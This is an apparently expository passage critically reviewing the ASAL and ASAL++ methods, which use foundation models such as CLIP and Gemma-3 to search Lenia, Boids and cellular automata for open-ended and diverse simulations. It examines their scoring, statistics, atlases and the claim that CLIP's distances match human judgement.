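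Kumar and colleagues also mapped the whole family of rules with UMAP, a technique that flattens points from a many-dimensional space onto a page and tries to keep neighbours together. Each point on the map is the embedding of a rule's final picture. The highest-scoring rules sit close together on a small island, apart from most of the others, and they take this as a sign of meaningful structure. The clustering does mean that the scores aren't random, but it also means that high-scoring rules end in similar-looking pictures. Those pictures may be typical of automata that keep producing new patterns, or CLIP's embedding may be unusually sensitive to small changes in that one texture.

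### Where the Game of Life ranks

The Game of Life is the obvious check on the score, because people have studied it for decades and still find new patterns in it. It ranks in the top 5% of the family's 262,144 rules, a group of about 13,100. That is encouraging, but a score with no connection to open-endedness would still have a 1 in 20 chance of placing it there.

Many of the competing rules are also easy to beat. In 65,536 of them, a quarter of the family, empty space stays empty but a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly one live neighbour. Any finite pattern on an empty background then grows outwards from its corners at every step, so nothing like a glider can exist.

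A more convincing test would include more rules already known to be interesting. HighLife, for example, differs from the Game of Life only in that a dead cell also comes alive when it has six live neighbours, and it contains a small pattern that copies itself. Enthusiasts have catalogued dozens of such rules, and Kumar and colleagues cite one of the catalogues. If most of these rules ranked near the top, they would support the score much better than a single famous case can.

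The score measures how long a random start stays visually lively, but the Game of Life is famous largely for what it can do from a designed start. From a random start, it usually settles into scattered still blocks and blinking bars. The computers that people have built in it depend on carefully arranged starting grids, which random sampling would practically never produce.

Averaging also hides when the novelty occurred. Suppose that in one run the first eight comparisons each show a novelty of 0.20 and the other 23 show none. The average is about 0.052. A run with a novelty of 0.052 in every comparison gets the same score, although only the second run is still producing anything new at the end. Kumar and colleagues plot the scores over the course of the simulations, so they have the data to tell such cases apart. Ranking rules by novelty in the last quarter of the run would come closer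 to what people mean by open-endedness.

### Comparison with pixel distances

To test whether CLIP improved the search, Kumar and colleagues also searched for novelty in the raw pixels. They then traced the paths of the rule found with pixels, the rule found with CLIP, and the Game of Life through CLIP's embedding space. The path of the rule found with pixels converged, meaning its images became more and more alike as measured by CLIP. The path of the rule found with CLIP spread out even more than that of the Game of Life.

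It makes sense that pixel distance would be a poor guide, since a grid in which half the cells change at every step has enormous pixel novelty but would bore a person in seconds. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures all three paths with CLIP. The search picked the CLIP rule because its pictures spread out in that space, so the rule was almost bound to do well. The plot also shows only two of the 512 dimensions, though Kumar and colleagues avoided UMAP for it because they had found that UMAP adds structure to paths over time that isn't in the data.

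DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, could have provided a neutral evaluation. Kumar and colleagues use it elsewhere in the paper but don't report its results for these three rules.

### Why the search left out Lenia, Boids and neural cellular automata

The open-endedness search covers only one of ASAL's five substrates. Kumar and colleagues left out Lenia and Boids because preliminary experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in them. They left out neural cellular automata because they worried that these would keep changing without producing meaningful structure. They give no reason for leaving out Particle Life.

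Both reasons are sensible, but together they limit the result considerably. The paper uses the score to rank every rule in a small family. It doesn't show that an optimiser can use the score to find something open-ended in a large family, which a researcher would need in any substrate too big to search exhaustively.

Continuing novelty is plausibly hard to find in Lenia because its typical creature holds its shape and so doesn't produce new pictures. Kumar and colleagues measured this for one Lenia run by tracking how fast its CLIP embedding changed. One can estimate this speed by dividing the distance between the embeddings of two nearby frames by the number of steps between them. For example, if an embedding with only two numbers moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) in ten steps, the distance is about 0.28 and the speed is about 0.028 per step.

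In their run, the speed levelled off just when the simulation seemed to the researchers to have stopped changing in any important way. They suggest using this as a signal to end a simulation early. Stopping a 256-step run at step 100, for instance, avoids about 60% of the computation. However, the evidence is a single run, and a simulation may change again after a quiet period. For example, two gliders may cross an empty grid for a long time before they collide.

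A high speed also doesn't mean that a run is producing anything new. A run that flickers between two pictures has a high speed but almost no novelty. If the speed levels off close to zero, the run has settled.

### ASAL++

One way round Lenia's tendency to settle is to stop expecting novelty from a single rule. ASAL++, the method of Baid and colleagues, changes the rule in stages and uses a second foundation model to decide where to go next. This model is Gemma-3, from Google, in a small version that takes both video and text as input. The process goes as follows:

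1. A person writes the first prompt, such as "a caterpillar".
2. ASAL searches Lenia for a match to the prompt for 2,000 rounds.
3. Gemma-3 receives a video of the best run and generates the next prompt.
4. ASAL starts a new search from the best parameters so far, and the cycle repeats.

Baid and colleagues ran this for eight cycles from each of nine initial prompts. They hoped for what open-endedness researchers call stepping stones, intermediate results that lead somewhere nobody had planned. Someone who writes all the prompts in advance can't build on such results, because they can't react to what the simulation does.

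The method has two variants. In Evolved Supervised Targets, each search targets only the newest prompt, and Gemma-3 receives only that prompt along with the video. In Evolved Temporal Targets, each search targets the whole list of prompts so far, spread out along the rollout, and Gemma-3 receives the whole list. Its instructions describe the old prompts as "ecological niches that have already been explored" and include a request for something significantly different.

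Baid and colleagues measured the open-endedness score after the search instead of searching for a high one. The table below gives the average score over the eight cycles for each first prompt, and the gain in score from the first cycle to the last.

| First prompt | Newest prompt only: score | Newest prompt only: gain | Whole list: score | Whole list: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pepperoni pizza | 0.058 | 0.0168 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
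| a slime mould | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| a flower | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| the garden of eden | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.057 | −0.002 |
| an extraterrestrial life | 0.0575 | 0.027 | 0.037 | −0.0001 |
| a monkey | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| a caterpillar | 0.054 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.014 |
| a microbe | 0.044 | −0.012 | 0.051 | −0.003 |
| a fungus | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.047 | −0.020 |
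| Mean | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

The scores are low in absolute terms. A score of 0.05 means that a typical frame has a similarity of 0.95 to some earlier frame.

### Whether ASAL++ increased novelty

Baid and colleagues say that the average gain in the first variant is more than two standard deviations above zero, and conclude that ASAL++ increases diversity over plain ASAL. The nine gains in the table have a mean of 0.0095 and a standard error of 0.0042, which estimates how far the mean would typically stray by chance. The mean divided by the standard error, called t, is about 2.25. With nine prompts, t has to exceed 2.31 to pass the usual 5% test, so the result narrowly misses that threshold.

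A near miss like this is weak evidence for an effect, though 2.25 and 2.31 are too close to treat as opposites. The larger problem is that the first cycle comes after 2,000 rounds of searching and the last after 16,000, so the extra searching, rather than the new prompts, could account for the gain. Baid and colleagues found that 4,000 rounds on the caterpillar prompt gave a much better caterpillar than 2,000. Running plain ASAL on the first prompt for all 16,000 rounds would separate the two explanations.

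The second variant's gain of 0.002 is smaller than its standard error of 0.004, and Baid and colleagues accept that it amounts to no change. They also report that the first variant has the higher average score, 0.052 against 0.049. Most of that difference comes from the prompt "an extraterrestrial life", and without it the average difference is 0.001. A paired comparison across all nine prompts gives a t of about 1.1, so a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

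The score also measures novelty within a single simulation, whereas ASAL++ aims for novelty from one cycle to the next, and the evidence for that is visual. In the run that started with "an extraterrestrial life", the first variant jumped between quite different forms, and a purple glider from the first cycle had disappeared by the second. Such jumps produce new forms but bear little resemblance to evolution, in which later forms descend from earlier ones. The second variant showed more continuity. Starting from "a microbe", its prompts moved on to clusters and then to microbes that move, and Baid and colleagues saw traces of the earlier prompts in later runs.

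Some of this continuity may come from the captions rather than the pictures, though it is hard to tell how much. A row of Lenia blobs is easy to read as a story when the captions describe one. Removing the captions and asking people to put the images in each row in order would show whether people can see a progression in the pictures alone.

### Vanishing patterns, repeated prompts and biological words

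In some runs of ASAL++'s second variant, the pattern vanished and never came back. Patterns also vanished in the first variant, but less often, and a new prompt usually changed the parameters enough for something to reappear. Patterns cannot vanish in Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia that conserves the total mass on the grid, but Baid and colleagues saw no interesting behaviour when they tried it briefly.

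The second variant could also keep repeating a prompt. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 generated "fragment" in each of the last four cycles. Baid and colleagues suspect that Gemma-3 writes similar prompts because it sees the old ones. Averaging the prompts adds to the problem, since each one counts for less as the list grows. The second prompt makes up half of the target, but the eighth makes up only an eighth, so even a good new prompt then has little effect on the search. The researchers suggest making Gemma-3's output more random and giving more weight to an optional term in ASAL that rewards each moment for matching its own prompt better than the others.

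The third failure is a bias towards biology. When the first prompt was "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 dropped the pizza and suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues guess that the model's training data associates pictures like Lenia's with cellular automata or living things. That may be true, but the instructions for the second variant are a simpler explanation. They include references to artificial life, niches, evolution and "lifelike behaviour", so a model that followed them would probably answer in biological terms whatever was in the video. Repeating the experiment without references to life in the instructions would show how much of the bias comes from the wording.

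If the prompts all describe microbes and glowing organisms, CLIP will steer Lenia towards images that look like them. A trend towards biological-looking forms is then partly a result of the prompts, which makes it weaker evidence that the forms are lifelike.

Baid and colleagues also made the process branch by drawing several new prompts from Gemma-3 at each stage, and they arranged the results as a family tree. The branches differed a good deal after only a few cycles. In another tree, which began with "a dying star", a second language model supplied pairs of opposite conditions, such as "high energy" and "low energy", to push the branches apart. This made the pictures even more varied, but the extra model added a lot of computation. They report no scores for the trees, so the trees are best taken as demonstrations.

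### Can any fixed score measure open-endedness?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think that attempts to quantify open-endedness are misguided. Any measure depends on a model of what the system does, and an open-ended system will eventually do something that neither the model nor the measure covers. A fixed measure is therefore most likely to fail when the system becomes most interesting.

Stepney and Hickinbotham still see a use for measurement. Their example is Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are short programs that copy one another. Parasites appear, and the other molecules evolve resistance to them. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they began with measures that work for any evolving system, then designed new ones for the particular innovations that had appeared. This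 can't be fully automatic, because someone has to notice an innovation before designing a measure for it. Stepney and Hickinbotham conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms behind open-endedness, a view also expressed in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*.

The objection applies directly to ASAL, since CLIP's embedding is fixed before the search begins. Two Game of Life computers running different programs would both look like clouds of dots, and CLIP would probably give them nearly the same embedding, even if one was sorting numbers and the other was building a copy of itself. The same difficulty arises with Genelife, another system in the special issue, which extends the Game of Life by giving every live cell a genome that sets its local rules. A picture that shows only which cells are alive leaves out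 the genomes, where the evolution takes place.

Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, holds that endless variation alone doesn't make a system open-ended. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, divided novelty into variation, innovation and emergence. Roughly, variation fits the existing description of a system, whereas the other two require a new description. A blob of a new colour would be variation, and the first blob to reproduce would be innovation. ASAL's score doesn't distinguish between these, so the new colour would score higher if it moved the embedding further.

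In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and say that measuring open-endedness is both possible and important. They consider a system open-ended only relative to an observer. In their example, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find the designs new but could never understand them, or for an alien with vast knowledge of the subject, who understands them but learns nothing new.

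Their definition has two conditions. At time t, the observer has seen every artifact so far and predicts a later one, which appears at time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction. The system is novel if there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t, T')\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t, T)\right]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always improves the prediction:

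$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t', T)\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(t, T)\right]$$

Suppose that after 10 frames the observer's prediction error is 0.2 for frame 20 and 0.5 for frame 40. The later frame is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the error for frame 40 falls to 0.3 once the observer has seen 30 frames, the longer history has improved its prediction, as learnability requires.

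Television static fails this test because an observer soon learns that every frame is random, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels also fails because, although each channel may be a surprise, the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

ASAL's score includes only a version of the first condition. A slide show of unrelated photographs would score extremely well, because the score does not measure whether later pictures make sense in light of earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues feared something similar from neural cellular automata.

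Hughes and colleagues' observer also learns, while CLIP doesn't. ASAL compares new frames with earlier ones, but it compares them the same way throughout the run. To match the definition more closely, a search could train a small predictor on the embeddings from the first part of a run and test it on the rest. If predictions improved with more training frames while distant frames stayed harder to predict, the run would show both learnability and novelty.

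Even this wouldn't fully answer Stepney and Hickinbotham. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix its measure of error in advance, since otherwise it could find open-endedness in anything by redefining what it was looking at. But an innovation that doesn't affect that measure would still go unnoticed. Hughes and colleagues can consistently reply that the system isn't open-ended for that observer, but that doesn't settle whether the system is open-ended in itself. This limitation is acceptable for ASAL if its claims are only about what is new by CLIP's measure in a series of pictures.

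They also allow for open-endedness over a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, whose novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Cellular automata on a finite grid can also be open-ended only for a limited time. A grid of 64 by 64 cells has 2^4096 possible states, and each state completely determines the next, so every run must eventually repeat itself. That limit is too distant to matter in practice, but a run of 2,048 steps is very short by comparison. Running the top-ranked rules for a hundred times as long, on a larger grid, would show which still produce new pictures and which were only slow to settle.

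## Searching for a varied set of simulations

Illumination, the third of ASAL's searches, looks for thousands of simulations at once. It aims for a set in which no two pictures closely match. Sakana AI describes the result as an overview of what a substrate can produce and a step towards a taxonomy of artificial life forms.

Kumar and colleagues define the ideal set, θ₀ to θₙ, as follows:

$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\} = \underset{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}{\arg\min}\;\underset{\theta,\,T}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\cos\left(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta)\right),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\mathrm{img}}\left(\mathrm{RS}^{T}(\theta')\right)\right)\right]$$

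For each simulation θ, the program finds the other simulation θ′ whose picture at the same step is most similar, and records that similarity. A lower average of these similarities means a more varied set. Suppose simulations A and B have a similarity of 0.95, A and C 0.80, and B and C 0.85. The highest values are 0.95 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.85 for C, with a mean of 0.917. Replacing B with a simulation D that has similarities of 0.82 to A and 0.84 to C lowers the mean to 0.833.

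The formula for variety is nearly the same as the one for open-endedness, except that it compares a simulation with other simulations instead of comparing a frame with earlier frames. Even so, simulations can score very well on one measure and badly on the other. Thousands of Lenia patterns that each freeze early in a different shape would make an excellent varied set, although none of them does anything new after the first few steps. A single rule that produced new pictures forever would have an excellent open-endedness score, but a set of copies of it would have no variety.

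### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some of them and discards the worst. ASAL's version goes as follows:

1. The population starts as 8,192 identical sets of parameters, all zeros.
2. The program picks 32 members at random and copies them. It adds a small random number to every parameter of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.
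3. It runs the 32 new simulations and computes the CLIP embeddings of their pictures.
4. For each of the 8,224 candidates, it averages the distances to the two nearest neighbours in embedding space, and removes the candidate with the smallest average. It does this 32 times, which brings the population back to 8,192.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 100,000 rounds.

The search for a varied set runs 3.2 million new simulations, 20 times as many as a search for a single prompt. The method closely resembles novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011. Stanley later helped develop ASAL.

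The formula uses one nearest neighbour and the algorithm uses two, a difference Kumar and colleagues don't explain. In practice, the second neighbour helps break ties. Two nearly identical pictures are usually each other's nearest neighbours, so with only one neighbour they would tie for removal. Removing candidates one at a time also helps, because once one of the pair is gone, the other may be among the most distinctive pictures in the set.

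The same rule removes most dead patterns. Every Lenia pattern that vanishes leaves the same blank picture, so if there are three or more blanks, each has an average distance of 0 and they are the first candidates for removal. Unlike Chan's survival check, the rule can keep any number of patterns that overrun the grid, if CLIP places their textures far enough apart.

### Why the search uses nearest neighbours

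Variance is a more familiar measure of variety, but it can be high for a set with very little variety. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and four simulations lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, and the variance is 1.25. If they lie at 0, 0.1, 2.9 and 3 instead, the variance rises to about 2.1, although the set now has effectively two kinds of picture, each with a near copy. The average distance to the nearest neighbour falls from 1 to 0.1, which reflects the loss of variety much better. Kumar and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance also gave better results in practice, though they give no figures for the comparison.

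A single outlier can greatly increase the average nearest-neighbour distance. If the last of the four evenly spaced points moves from 3 to 30, the average jumps from 1 to 7.75. Cosine similarity can't fall below −1, which limits how extreme a picture can be in ASAL, but the algorithm still keeps an isolated picture whatever it looks like. A rendering glitch that resembled nothing else would stay in the population to the end. The algorithm doesn't measure whether a pattern is coherent, stable or attractive, so the claim that the set is "interestingly" diverse depends entirely on where CLIP puts the pictures.

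### What the search found in Lenia and Boids

In Lenia, the search produced a large set of patterns that Kumar and colleagues compare to microscope pictures of cells and bacteria. In Boids, it produced swarms that flock, snake, circle and form groups, among other behaviors. The team also ran this search on Particle Life but doesn't describe the results in the text.

The Boids result is good evidence that the search can find structure by itself. The search starts with a neural network whose parameters are all zero, which gives the same output for every input, so the agents don't respond to each other at first. The score doesn't refer to flocking either. The search found flocks because they look different from other arrangements of 128 agents. Flocks are also easy to recognise, which makes them a useful check on the method.

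The names for the other swarms are less reliable if they are based only on final pictures. Agents that form a ring at step 1,000 may be circling, or they may be spreading outwards from a point. Watching a swarm's rollout shows which it is doing.

Sakana AI also used the set in an experiment that let different "species" of Boids enter each other's worlds partway through a run. This requires a varied collection of swarms, which would be tedious to build by hand. Sakana AI describes some of the resulting relationships as symbiotic and others as invasive or destructive, but these descriptions are interpretations of videos.

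### How to read the simulation atlas

8,192 pictures are too many to view in a list, so Kumar and colleagues arrange them in a "simulation atlas". They compute the CLIP embedding of each simulation's final picture and project the embeddings into two dimensions with UMAP. They then divide the projection into a grid and show in each tile the simulation nearest to the sampled point, leaving the tile empty if it contains no simulation. In the Lenia atlas, patterns of similar colour and shape appear near one another.

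UMAP records which points are nearest neighbours in the original space, then moves points around the page until those neighbours are close together again. This preserves local groups fairly well, but the distances between groups are much less reliable. Kumar and colleagues avoided UMAP for their automata's paths over time because of similar distortion.

Flattening 512 dimensions onto a page unavoidably distorts some of the distances between points. On a page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while in 512 dimensions 513 points can. An illuminated set is especially hard to flatten because the search has spent 100,000 rounds pushing its members apart. Two Lenia patterns on opposite sides of the atlas may be at least as similar, by CLIP's measure, as two that are a few tiles apart.

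The atlas also can't show which forms are common, because a tile that stands for 200 nearly interchangeable patterns looks the same as a tile that stands for one. An empty tile means only that the search found nothing that UMAP placed there, so the substrate might still be able to produce patterns of that kind.

Kumar and colleagues show randomly sampled simulations beside each atlas for comparison. This is the right baseline, but the atlas has an advantage over a plain random sample because its pictures are taken from all over the map using a grid. Applying the same grid to 8,192 random simulations would make the comparison fair.

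Colour may account for part of the variety in Lenia. Chan's software displays the three channels as red, green and blue. If ASAL's pictures do the same, a blob strongest in the first channel looks red and one strongest in the second looks green. CLIP may place the two far apart even if they have the same shape and move in the same way. Recomputing the embeddings from greyscale pictures would show how much of the variety depends on colour.

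Kumar and colleagues could test how complete an atlas is on a substrate small enough to search exhaustively. They already have embeddings for every life-like cellular automaton, so they could run the illumination search on that family with a population of a few hundred and count how many of the known kinds of picture it missed. Without such a test, an atlas is a sample of what the search reached, which is less than the overview Sakana AI describes.

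### Were the forms "previously unseen"?

The ASAL paper calls the discovery of "previously unseen" Lenia and Boids lifeforms a major result, but it reports no comparison with any catalogue of known forms. A Lenia simulation in ASAL has 3,117 adjustable numbers, so almost any random setting is new in the trivial sense that nobody has run it before. The claim is interesting only if the forms are new in kind, and checking this requires a list of the kinds already known.

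Chan's catalogue of Lenia species covers the original one-channel version, so it's a poor match for ASAL's three-channel patterns. His second paper is a closer match, because it describes multi-channel patterns with a central "nucleus", a surrounding "membrane" and movable "pseudopods". Chan nicknamed them "virtual eukaryotes" after the type of cell that makes up animals and plants. Lenia patterns that look like cells were therefore not new in 2024. Some of ASAL's may still differ from his in interesting ways, but the ASAL paper doesn't identify which ones or how.

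Boids seems to have no comparable catalogue, and the version searched is unusual because a neural network replaces Reynolds's rules. Kumar and colleagues write that ASAL "rediscovers" flocking, so they do distinguish between old and new behaviour there. But animals and simulated swarms also circle and form groups, and it isn't clear which of the other behaviours were new.

*Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) shows that a claim of novelty can be much more specific. The researchers studied the original one-channel Lenia, where a kernel and two numbers, μ and σ, define each rule. For each of eight kernels, they tested about 10,000 combinations of μ and σ. They ran each rule for about 7,000 steps from each of 576 starting grids, which were 64 patches of random noise in each of nine sizes. The program checked whether each run had entered a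 loop and, if not, whether its centre of mass had settled around a fixed point. A pattern that keeps travelling fails both checks. After testing more than 100,000 rules, the researchers found that runs that failed both usually did contain moving forms.

Hudcová and colleagues then compared their map with the one Chan had published for a similar kernel. Chan's map stops at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.12 because nobody expected self-sustaining forms beyond those values. Hudcová's group found some there and call them new families. The kernels aren't identical and "family" is still a judgement, but readers can check the claim of novelty against Chan's map.

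A map like this isn't possible for ASAL's version of Lenia, whose rule alone has 45 numbers. But Kumar and colleagues could have used CLIP embeddings only to match each of their patterns with the closest published three-channel pattern, then asked people who know Lenia well to judge whether the new pattern was different.

### What Chan's pattern contributes

The Lenia search has a large head start because its parameter space is centred on a solution from Chan's second paper. The whole population starts at zero, the centre of that space, so the search appears to begin with 8,192 copies of the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues don't say which of Chan's patterns it is.

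Finding such a pattern is a large part of the work. *Looking for Complexity at Phase Boundaries in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2024) reports that gliders are extremely uncommon in a random search of multi-channel Lenia's parameters, but fairly common near the boundary between rules under which patterns die and rules under which they survive. A successful pattern supplies both a rule from the rare regions that support stable forms and a starting state that works with it. ASAL then explores from there by mutation.

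The final patterns may not be very far from the starting one. If the steps in a line of descent are independent, 100 mutations shift a typical parameter by only about 1, since the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. ASAL also keeps the rule's parameters within fixed limits for stability. It would be easy to report how far the final patterns are from the starting one, in parameters and in appearance, and this would show how much of the variety the search added.

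Much of the variety may come from the starting states, which account for nearly all of the parameters, rather than from the rules. Chan found that a single rule of the type he called "Aquarium" could support several stable forms, some stationary and others moving straight ahead or in circles. Two neighbours in ASAL's atlas could be two such forms under nearly the same rule. Running each rule from the other's starting state would show whether they are.

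Chan had also used mutation to explore around a known pattern. One of his programs repeatedly made a small change to a pattern's rule and continued from each version that survived. This suggests testing what CLIP adds directly by starting from the same pattern, making the same 3.2 million mutated copies, and keeping random survivors instead of those far apart in CLIP's space. If people found the two collections equally varied, CLIP would be contributing very little. Kumar and colleagues instead replaced CLIP with DINOv2 or raw pixels and kept the starting pattern the same throughout.

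### Halfway between two Boids simulations

The Boids experiment with a straight line between two simulations helps explain why the algorithm takes such small steps. Kumar and colleagues took the weights of two simulations, θ₁ and θ₂, and mixed them in changing proportions:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2$$

The mixture is the first simulation at α = 0 and the second at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two simulations. The researchers ran each mixture and measured the cosine similarity between its final picture and the original's. They take the disorder of the mixtures as a sign that the parameter space is nonlinear and chaotic.

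That conclusion is plausible, but a straight line between two neural networks can pass through useless ones for a much duller reason. Consider a tiny steering network with one input, x, for how far to one side a neighbour is. It has two internal units, and its output is

$$a_1\max(0,\,w_1x) + a_2\max(0,\,w_2x)$$

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, the output is x, so the agent turns towards its neighbour. Swapping the two units gives w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1, a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1, and the output is still x. Halfway between the two sets of weights, all four weights are 0 and the agent never turns.

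Disorder along the straight line doesn't prove that disorder separates the two behaviours, because a curved path between them might be orderly all the way. The experiment also covers only one pair of simulations, so it can't show how common such gaps are.

The result does show that averaging the parameters of two good swarms is a bad way to get a third. ASAL's illumination algorithm avoids this by making each child a slightly altered copy of a single parent. It also keeps thousands of parents, so the search doesn't depend on one path through the parameter space. Averaging is a problem for users of the atlas too. Two swarms that sit side by side because they look alike may have quite different weights, so someone who wants a form between them can't just average their parameters.

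### Other ways to define difference

LeniaBreeder, which Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully released in 2024, also searches for variety in Lenia, and ASAL's Lenia experiments use its code. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for solutions that differ from one another and also do well on some measure of quality. ASAL's illumination does not have this quality requirement.

One of LeniaBreeder's two algorithms, MAP-Elites, uses traits that a researcher picks in advance, such as mass and speed. It divides each trait into ranges, and each combination of ranges is a niche, so ten ranges of mass and ten of speed make 100 niches. It alters an existing pattern, simulates the result, measures its mass and speed, and puts it in the matching niche if that niche is empty or holds a worse pattern. The other algorithm, AURORA, learns its own traits by training an autoencoder, a neural network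 that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them as closely as possible. AURORA uses those numbers in place of mass and speed.

Which patterns count as different depends on the definition of variety, as three hypothetical patterns illustrate: a motionless green disc, an identical disc that glides, and a motionless red ring with the same mass as the discs. MAP-Elites, using mass and speed as traits, separates the gliding disc from the others but puts the motionless disc and the ring in the same niche, where only one can stay. CLIP easily separates the ring from the discs but gives the two discs nearly the same embedding, since a still picture doesn't show movement. An autoencoder trained on still pictures would probably separate the ring too. It might also separate two motionless discs in different corners of the grid, because rebuilding the pictures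 requires their positions, although few people would call them different forms.

Measured traits are easy to understand. A claim to have found a heavier or faster pattern than any before it is easy to check, unlike a claim about distance in CLIP's space. But someone has to think of the traits first, and a search based on them does not reward a form that is remarkable for some other reason.

Learned features avoid this, but researchers disagree about their usefulness. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, which builds on LeniaBreeder and AURORA, treats automatic feature discovery as fundamental to open-endedness because it lets the system adapt without human help. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an autoencoder trained only on Lenia pictures will learn the differences that people care about. Baid and colleagues object that the statistical measures chosen for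 AURORA limit what can evolve, and that people cannot describe the outcome they want. CLIP accepts descriptions, but its features stay fixed during the search, whereas AURORA can redefine its niches as new patterns appear.

*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019), an earlier study of Lenia, also sorts patterns by type before measuring their variety. It first separates dead patterns from living ones, then divides the living ones into "animals" and "non-animals", whose activity usually spreads over the whole grid. It measures the variety of the animals separately, so a search can't do well on that measure by collecting thousands of different background textures. Sorting ASAL's 8,192 Lenia patterns the same way would take little work and would show how many of them are self-contained forms.

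## Whether the embedding model sees what people see

ASAL's scores are useful only if CLIP's distances are a fair substitute for human judgement. Kumar and colleagues argue that they are, and their argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a simulation is interesting depends on how it looks to people.
2. CLIP represents pictures much as people do. Pictures that look alike to people lie close together in its embedding space, and pictures that look different lie far apart.
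3. Therefore, pictures that are novel or varied by CLIP's measure are also novel or varied to people.

The first premise is partly a choice about what to study. Someone who wants to know whether a Lenia pattern reproduces doesn't need to care how it looks. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that being novel isn't the same as being interesting.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Kumar and colleagues write that the model's representations are "related to human representations", and infer that a sequence of pictures that is novel in the model's representation will also be novel to a person. A relation is too weak to support that inference. Height and weight are related, yet a list of the ten tallest people in a town would be a poor guide to the ten heaviest. ASAL keeps the pictures with the highest scores, so CLIP's scores have to match human judgment for those pictures in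 particular.

The premise also covers two abilities: comparing a picture with a text and comparing pictures with each other. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Earlier research on models and human judgement

Kumar and colleagues support the second premise mainly by citing earlier research, including three papers co-written by Phillip Isola, one of ASAL's developers. In the first, from 2018, Richard Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Distances between the internal features of neural networks predicted the answers better than traditional similarity formulas did, even though many of the networks had learned only to recognise objects. But the patches differed in things like blur and noise, so the result is weak evidence that a network would agree with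 people about whether two Lenia blobs look like the same kind of creature. The experiment also came three years before CLIP.

The second paper, by Stephanie Fu, Isola and colleagues in 2023, is closer to what ASAL needs because it deals with larger differences, such as pose and layout. The researchers collected human judgements about synthetic pictures and used them to train a better measure of similarity. Their work is good evidence that embeddings are a useful starting point, but it also suggests that ready-made embeddings still differed from human judgement, since otherwise the extra training would have had little to correct.

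In the third, from 2024, Minyoung Huh, Isola and colleagues proposed that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Kumar and colleagues mention this when discussing which model to use, and suggest that the choice may not matter much. But models' representations can match one another without matching what people see. It is also unclear what convergence on a representation of the world would mean for a Lenia pattern, which doesn't depict anything in the world.

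### Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 or raw pixels

Kumar and colleagues also repeated the illumination search in Lenia and Boids with either DINOv2 or a low-level representation based on pixels in place of CLIP, and kept everything else the same. They found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing "human-aligned diversity", and both better than pixels.

The result for pixels is easy to believe. If a white square 10 pixels wide moves 10 pixels to the side on a black background, 200 pixels change. Cutting a square hole 4 pixels wide in its middle changes only 16. Most people would say that the first change moves the same shape and the second makes a new one. A search based on pixel distance would count the move as the larger change, and could easily fill its population with copies of one pattern in different positions.

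The evidence comparing CLIP with DINOv2 is much weaker. The researchers compared the sets of pictures by eye, and the May 2025 revision of their preprint reports no outside raters and no statistics. A slight advantage for CLIP is the kind of difference people can imagine when they know which model produced which set. One caption in the preprint describes both models as "significantly better" than pixels, but the main text has "qualitatively better", which is more accurate. The abstract of the journal version by Kumar and colleagues keeps the claim that foundation models quantify phenomena "in a human-aligned way" but mentions no study with people.

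If DINOv2 really is almost as good as CLIP, that is mildly encouraging for ASAL, because it means the varied sets don't depend on a quirk of CLIP or on its training with captions. The comparison isn't evidence about the search for simulations that match a prompt, since DINOv2 has no text encoder and can't do that search.

A small study could make this comparison properly. Researchers could show people three Lenia patterns at a time and ask which is the odd one out. The model's choice would be the picture outside the pair with the highest CLIP similarity. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and the rate at which people agree with one another would indicate the best result to expect from a model. With 500 sets of three, the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

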